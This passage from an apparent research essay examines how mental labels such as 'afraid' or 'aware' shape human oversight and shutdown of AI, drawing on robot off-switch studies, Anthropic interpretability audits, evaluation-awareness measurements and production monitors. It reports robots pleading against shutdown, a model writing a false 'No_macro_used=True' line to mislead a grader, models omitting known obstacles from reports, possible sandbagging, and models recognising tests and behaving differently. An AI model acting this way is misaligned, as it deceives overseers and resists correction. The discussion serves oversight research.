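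Students identified the type and heading of each ship they saw through a simulated submarine periscope. An automated assistant called SAM offered an answer that was right half the time, and participants could accept or replace it. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, with a rising or falling tone at random, or with a rising tone on whichever part of the answer was wrong.

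The researchers calculated d' from how often people accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The averages for the 93 people in the analysis were as follows:

| SAM's voice | Rated humanlikeness | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 2.06 |
| Random changes of tone | 1.65 | 2.16 |
| Rising tone on errors | 2.02 | 4.54 |

With a neutral criterion, a d' of 2.1 corresponds to about 85% correct decisions and a d' of 4.5 to about 99%. The random changes of tone made SAM seem more human but did not help people judge its advice, while the informative tone helped a great deal. SAM's appearance made no difference to d', but people rated the robot and the lens as equally humanlike, so this part of the experiment may not have tested what the researchers intended.

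The informative voice was a perfect error signal, and participants had practised recognising it. No real label on a model's internal state is that reliable. Carter and colleagues did not test a plain warning light that gave the same information, so their experiment can't show whether a humanlike signal is better than an equally accurate neutral one. It does show that a signal can seem more human without being more useful. By analogy, a signal labelled "afraid" might help an operator if the model tends to make mistakes when the signal is high, but it would help by predicting mistakes rather than by suggesting that the model has a mind.

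### Robots that ask to stay on

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues introduced the off switch to this research in 2007, when they asked participants to play a cooperative game with a robot and then switch it off. Participants hesitated about three times as long if the robot had made intelligent or agreeable suggestions, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018).

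Horstmann and colleagues tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. They recruited 89 people, nearly all of them students, and excluded four because of technical problems, leaving 85 for analysis. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot.

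For half the participants, the robot was sociable. It told jokes, described its supposed experiences and said it was looking forward to its birthday. For the others, it was polite but businesslike. At the end, the experimenter said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In half of each group, the robot then pleaded to stay on and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

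| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who left it on | 13 of 43 | 1 of 42 |
| Average hesitation before switching it off | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Hesitation after a sociable conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Hesitation after a businesslike conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The robot's plea affected whether people switched it off (p < 0.001). The 14 people who left it on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, often because it had said it was scared, and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons had little to do with the robot's mind. Three people said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

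The researchers expected sociability to make people more reluctant to switch the robot off, but it had no significant effect on how many left it on. Among those who switched off an objecting robot, people who had talked to the sociable version acted sooner. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional outburst from a businesslike robot confused people, who then needed time to make sense of it, and that it was less confusing to those who had already heard the robot talk about its birthday.

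The hesitation times require some caution because they exclude everyone who left the robot on, probably the most reluctant participants. The times after a businesslike conversation and a plea also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average. People can hesitate out of curiosity as well as concern.

Participants liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked it better reported more stress afterwards. A humanlike system could therefore make shutdown more unpleasant for an operator without delaying it.

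If surprise explains the long delays, where a mental label appears could matter. "Afraid" might be more surprising on a screen of error counts and processing times than in a chatbot that often talks about feelings. This is speculation, because Horstmann and colleagues used no labels.

### Attitudes, instructions and a collapsing arm

Participants with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about as long to switch off the robot whether or not it objected, while those with less negative attitudes took longer when it did. People who were enthusiastic about technology also seemed to take longer when the robot objected, although the evidence that they differed from less enthusiastic people was weaker (p = 0.077). AI operators are probably enthusiastic about technology, so their technical background may not protect them from this effect.

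A later study suggests that people's attitudes towards robots affect the decision itself as well as the delay. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which a robot asked to stay on, contradicting a human instruction. Participants with positive attitudes were more likely to do what the robot asked, while those with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off.

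Instructions can also overcome strong reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced the learner in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot. An experimenter urged participants to give the robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Participants showed compassion and discomfort, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human learner. In another study, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when instructed to, and most giggled or laughed as they did so.

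The instruction in Horstmann and colleagues' own study was much weaker. Participants rated it 2.92 on average, on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice). The 30% who left the objecting robot on therefore came from a group that had little reason to turn it off and was unsure whether anyone wanted them to. A clear order might have produced a much lower figure.

Oberlender and Erel's own experiment shows that people can see something like a death in a robot's shutdown even when the robot doesn't plead to stay on. Forty students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were following their work. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch to prevent overheating. For half the participants, all the motors cut out at once, as usual, and the arm collapsed, while for the others the arm slowly folded inwards before the motors stopped.

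Of the 20 people who saw the ordinary shutdown, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the slow version did so, while the rest described it more neutrally, often as going to sleep. People also rated the arm that folded itself up as more intelligent and more alive.

The researchers conclude that every participant anthropomorphised the movement, but some of the comments they quote do not support this. One person "thought it broke down for a moment", and another described the arm returning to its place. Both are ordinary ways to talk about a machine. The difference between the two groups is still striking. Participants gave their descriptions after pressing the switch, so the experiment can't show whether the shutdown movement would make them less willing to press it again.

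These participants came up with words such as "dying" themselves. Removing mental terms from an operator's screen would not stop operators from using their own, especially if the system's behavior suggests them. But AI models usually have no body to collapse, so shutting one down gives operators much less to interpret.

### From a plea to a label

A robot's plea and the label "afraid" both present a machine as having an experience that shutdown might affect. Eight people in Horstmann and colleagues' study gave sympathy as a reason for leaving the robot on. A label could in principle evoke the same feeling, though the two situations differ in other ways.

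| | Robot's plea | "Afraid" on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who attributes the fear | The robot, speaking about itself | A researcher or a program |
| What it asks for | To stay on | Nothing |
| Social pressure | A voice and a body in the room | A word beside a number |
| Instruction | "If you would like to" | Often a written procedure |
| Professional duty | None | Preventing harm |
| Cost of not intervening | None | Possibly serious |

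Most of these differences suggest that a label would have a weaker effect than a plea. Refusing a direct request feels rude, even when it comes from a robot, but an operator can ignore a label without refusing anyone. Operators also have a reason to intervene and may have to explain later why they did not, whereas the students lost nothing by leaving the robot on.

A label on an internal signal could be more persuasive than a robot's plea. People can dismiss the plea as a recording because somebody programmed it, but the label looks like the result of a measurement, so an operator may take it as independent evidence that the model really is afraid. That would be a mistake with an emotion vector, which can respond to fear in the text without showing that the model feels any.

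Even a small effect could matter, as a rough calculation shows. When the robot made no plea, 41 of 42 people switched it off, compared with 30 of 43 when it did. In the standard normal units used for c, that is a shift of about 1.5 towards not intervening. The operator in the earlier invented example stopped 35 of 50 harmful cases with a neutral label. If a feeling word shifted that operator's criterion by the full 1.5 and left sensitivity unchanged, the operator would stop only about nine. With a tenth of that shift, the operator would stop about 32, and needless interventions would fall from 95 to about 73.

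The full shift is not a realistic forecast of a label's effect. It is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the one person who left the silent robot on. Researchers would need to test labels directly and include some cases in which the system really is doing harm.

When an AI agent writes "please don't shut me down," it makes a first-person request, as a pleading robot does. But as with a label, there is no body, and the operator may read the words hours later. Researchers could show operators the same transcript with this sentence, with the label "afraid of shutdown" from a separate monitor, or with a neutral description of the monitor's signal. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much of operators' reluctance to shut the agent down depends on a direct request.

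### Planning words and feeling words

Mental labels may differ from one another as much as they differ from neutral labels. A signal that rises before a model resists being stopped could be labeled "planning to avoid shutdown" or "afraid of shutdown." The first label gives the operator a reason to intervene quickly, because it suggests that the model may act against them, while the second gives them a reason to hesitate, because it suggests that intervening would hurt the model. In signal detection terms, "planning" should lower the operator's criterion for intervening and "afraid" should raise it, even if both labels convey the same information about what the model will do.

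An experiment that grouped both words as "mental labels" could therefore find no average effect even if each word had a strong one. The Corion experiments provide some indirect support for separating them, since describing an AI as autonomous increased perceived harm and describing it as sentient increased moral consideration. But each description also had some of the other's effect.

Waytz and colleagues argue that a machine seems better at its job, whatever the job is, when people think it has a mind. For example, they expect a robot built to kill to seem more lethal and sinister if it appears able to plan. They did not test this, but it suggests that agency words could produce opposite reactions. An operator who reads that a coding agent "plans ahead" may check its work less often, while one who reads that it "plans to get around the access controls" should stop it.

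Words for feelings do not always invite sympathy, either. A frightened person seems to need protection, but an angry one may be dangerous. "Desperate" could suggest a need for protection or danger, so an operator's response might depend on whether the word appears on the screen beside a request to shut the system down or beside a log of suspicious commands.

The robot's plea in Horstmann and colleagues' study expressed both a wish and a fear. Six people mentioned its will and eight mentioned feeling sorry for it, so people's reluctance to switch it off did not come only from attributing feelings to it. They may also hesitate to override something that seems to have preferences. To separate these reasons, researchers could have one robot say that it wants to stay on and another say only that it is scared.

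The wording of the control may matter as well as the wording of the signal. In its plea, the robot said it feared the darkness would be permanent. The arm that collapsed reminded people of death, while the arm that folded itself up seemed to be going to sleep. Programmers often call stopping a process "killing" it. Operators who see "afraid" might be more willing to press a button marked "pause" than one marked "kill", particularly if they can resume the run later.

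## Reports of mental terms in audits, workplaces and the news

Auditors at AI companies read and write mental terms when they decide whether a model is fit for release. Unlike the experiments with students and members of the public, their reports describe trained people working on real problems. But nobody gave the same auditors different labels for the same signals, so the reports can't show whether plainer labels would have changed what the auditors did.

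### How auditors traced replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Before the model's release, Anthropic's auditors investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences. In one conversation involving self-harm, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's sentences suggested the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian.

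To test whether the vodka explained the Russian reply, the auditors changed it to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. The tool's text had also referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The auditors then took five transcripts, in which the model switched to a different language each time, and counted how often the tool's text named each language. It named the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it and almost never named other foreign languages, so the tool was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

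The auditors suspected the training data because these references often appeared before any plausible cue. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. They later found training examples like this.

The training examples are much stronger evidence than the tool's sentences, because anyone can read them without the tool. To prove that the examples caused the problem, the auditors would have had to train the model without them and see whether the switching stopped. The count of language names is weaker evidence. It compared languages only within transcripts that ended in a switch, so it can't show how often the tool would suggest a foreign language when the model kept to English.

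The mental wording may have helped the auditors. They could have made the same count with a bare label such as "Russian", but that label might have led them to look for an excess of Russian text. The idea that the model had a theory about the user's native language points more specifically to translated prompts. This is the best argument for mental descriptions in the audit, although it depends on a guess about what the auditors would have done without one.

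In another case, the model kept giving 48 as an answer although its working gave 24, and it seemed increasingly frustrated. The auditors already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer, and the tool helped them trace the behaviour to training data. An operator told only that the model was "frustrated" would have known that something was wrong, but not where to look for the cause.

### "Deception" that appeared only at the answer

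The auditors also noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model gave the user 491 as the answer and did not mention the conflict.

The decoded sentences referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. They also used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends in 91" had been active while the model read the problem, and this early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

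The graphs show where 491 came from but don't test what the model intended. The conclusion about deception therefore depends on timing and on a tool that can miss things. An operator whose screen showed "deception" for the whole session would have had even less evidence.

A later audit examined Claude Mythos Preview, which had used a macro (a shortcut that stands for a longer piece of code) despite instructions not to, and had written "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The tool's text described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. An auditor could confirm that the line was false by reading the script, but the claim about motive came only from the tool, so an auditor would have good reason to report the script without that claim.

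The closest thing to a comparison of labels comes from the AI auditors that searched for a model's hidden motive. Some had the sentence tool and others had features from a sparse autoencoder. The features picked out individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive, and did not reliably help. The sentences often described a habit as exploiting a known bias in the scoring system, which was the motive. Because the two tools gave the auditors different information, the results can't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The sentences were also less useful when an auditor could search the documents that had planted the motive. Searching alone worked well, and the researchers call the sentences "almost a distraction" in that setting.

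### What "evaluation awareness" counts

Companies test models on the assumption that they will behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so auditors look for "evaluation awareness". Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test, but it might also suspect one without writing so, which is harder to detect.

Nobody can check such a belief directly. The auditors could look for faulty training data to confirm their interpretation about Russian, but no document records what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the tool's sentences changed too.

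They ran the tool on transcripts from 16 tests of Opus 4.6, seven of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and nine of its capabilities. For comparison, they also ran it on internal coding sessions, ordinary user conversations, and conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, since these last can resemble safety tests. A transcript counted as showing awareness if the text for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens indicated it.

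By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 tests. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. The rate was under 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations and 4% in the internal coding sessions.

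The researchers treat the 4% as a rough background rate of false alarms. It comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. A test's rate of 6% is therefore not clearly above the background, but a rate of 26% is.

The choice of 50 tokens also affects the rates. If each token has a chance p of producing a flag, independently of the others, the share of flagged transcripts with n tokens is

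R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 26% with 50 tokens implies a per-token probability p of about 0.6%. With the same p, the rate would be 14% with 25 tokens and 45% with 100. Tokens in one transcript are not independent, so changing the number of tokens would probably change the rate less than this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method of combining the tokens arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

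A language model judged which sentences indicated awareness, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as aware because GPQA is a benchmark for AI models, but it did not count "Indian chemistry exam format", although both describe the style of a question. The agreement shows that the grader applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection about benchmark formatting.

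To compare artificial and realistic inputs, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 tests. One formal chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rates fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrite removed the exam format and made the request more believable, so either change could explain a fall. Researchers could separate the two by adding strong hints of a test to a casual message, and by giving a believable everyday reason for a question that keeps its lettered options.

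The blackmail test is a useful check on the tool because the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test. The tool missed some of these remarks. Sampling does not fully explain the misses, because even the text produced from tokens next to the remarks showed no sign of awareness. Since the tool missed the suspicion where the researchers had the best reason to expect it, an operator should not treat the absence of a flag as reassuring.

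Auditors could instead ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the question may prompt the model to put together clues it had not connected at the time, and that a deceptive model could lie.

For many decisions, a neutral label such as "resembles a known test" would be enough. An auditor who read either that label or "aware" could rewrite the test to look more realistic and run it again. "Aware" also suggests that the model acts differently because it recognises the test. The auditor can check this by comparing the model's behaviour in the two versions, and the result of that comparison also matters most for deciding whether to trust the test.

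### How a measurement becomes a belief

Even within Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, the wording is less cautious in the opening summary than in the main text. In the main text, they call the model's belief unobservable and refer to "NLA-measured awareness", which names the measuring tool. In the summary, which is all that many readers will see, they describe "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

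Anthropic's public announcement makes stronger claims than the paper in places. It describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts" and reports that, according to the tool, Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The paper warns against reading its rates this way. In the Russian case, the paper says the faulty training data corroborated a hypothesis, while the announcement refers to data "that caused this". But the announcement also says that Anthropic's researchers try to confirm the tool's findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

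News reports use similar terms. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, covers an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's remark, quoted in the headline, expresses a suspicion, but the headline then states that the model "knows when it's being evaluated". To know this, the model would have to be right and be able to tell tests from ordinary use. The article's opening makes the slightly more careful claim that the model "often understands" when it is being tested.

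The effect of such reports on readers is uncertain. Hou and colleagues found that humanlike wording in news articles made little difference to people's opinions, but they kept the information the same, so their result does not cover wording that changes the claim, such as replacing "suspects" with "knows".

OpenAI also uses the term in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), where one of the main findings is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. "Signs of" is a sensible qualification because it leaves open what the signs indicate.

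At least one experienced reader drew a much stronger conclusion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if the signs are increasing, it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. Mowshowitz also worries that the model may have deliberately underperformed on biology tests. Dennett's argument suggests that an operator should use a belief in this way, by discounting what the model does in a test. But an increase in signs of awareness does not imply that future models will always be aware. Mowshowitz already considered the previous model highly aware, so the new wording may have had little to do with the conclusion.

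OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning that the model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded. "Metagaming" makes the model sound like a scheming player, but an operator can tell from "verbalized" that the evidence is text someone can read. OpenAI revised the names and content of this section six days after publishing the card, so the company evidently thought the terms needed attention.

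The GPT-6.2 card also has a section called "Blocker Deception". The card's overview describes what appears to be the same behaviour more plainly, as the new models being more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. That description gives an operator reason to check whether the work is complete. The word "deception" adds a claim about intent, and an operator who accepts it might reasonably distrust the rest of the report as well.

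### Labels in production monitors

Operators will probably see more descriptions of model internals, because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also writes that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" (Lindsey's quotation marks) when it acted.

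According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that their tool wrote about 500 tokens for every activation it described, which made it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. A monitor for long sessions would therefore have to sample, as the awareness measure did, or use a method that needs less computation.

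People who receive alerts from such a monitor may have much less time than the Opus 4.6 auditors did. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent can't search its training data first, and may not be able to replay the session with a different word. An operator who receives the alert "the model is trying to avoid detection" may have to act on a claim that an auditor would have treated as a hypothesis. Pausing the agent and reading its recent commands is a sensible response because it takes little effort and doesn't depend on the claim being true.

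### Tools and teammates

Developers influence oversight before any operator sees a label, because they decide which outputs a person must review. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees described the role of a language model in two ways, as a tool under human control or as a teammate that shares in the reasoning.

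Describing the model as a tool was associated with explicit review, limits on what the model could do, and a person who could override it and was responsible for the result. Describing it as a teammate was associated with uncertainty about who was responsible. One researcher said that when a model starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Some teams delayed or abandoned systems they considered technically capable because they could not settle who was responsible. Participants were more comfortable treating the model as a teammate for brainstorming, provided that a person made the final judgement.

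In these interviews, descriptions of the model as a teammate more often accompanied hesitation than the excessive trust that critics of humanlike language might have expected. The hesitation was mainly about who would answer for a mistake, so a team could be very worried about responsibility and still overestimate the model's accuracy.

Participants may have called a system a tool because their team already reviewed its output, so the link between tool language and review does not show that the word "tool" makes people review more. The interviewers did not introduce either term. They asked people to describe real situations and then looked for patterns in the answers. In some accounts, the change in practice did come first, and the description followed from it. Teams that wanted a system to be more like a tool narrowed its tasks or added review steps. One participant said, "We limited what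 it could do so reviews stayed human."

The task could also explain both how people describe a model and how they review its work. A model that drafts text for a person to edit is easy to describe as a tool and easy to review, while one that interprets research findings or recommends decisions looks more like a colleague and is harder to review. Vishwarupe and colleagues followed up with 15 of the participants, but only to refine the categories. The interviews record what people said about their work, but not how often they overrode a model or whether they were right to do so.

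Researchers could test these explanations against each other with an experiment. They would give developers the same system specification and error rate, but describe the system to half of them as a tool and to the other half as a teammate. Each developer would then decide where a person must approve the system's output. If the teammate group required fewer approvals, or put them in worse places, the word "teammate" would have weakened oversight before any operator used the system.
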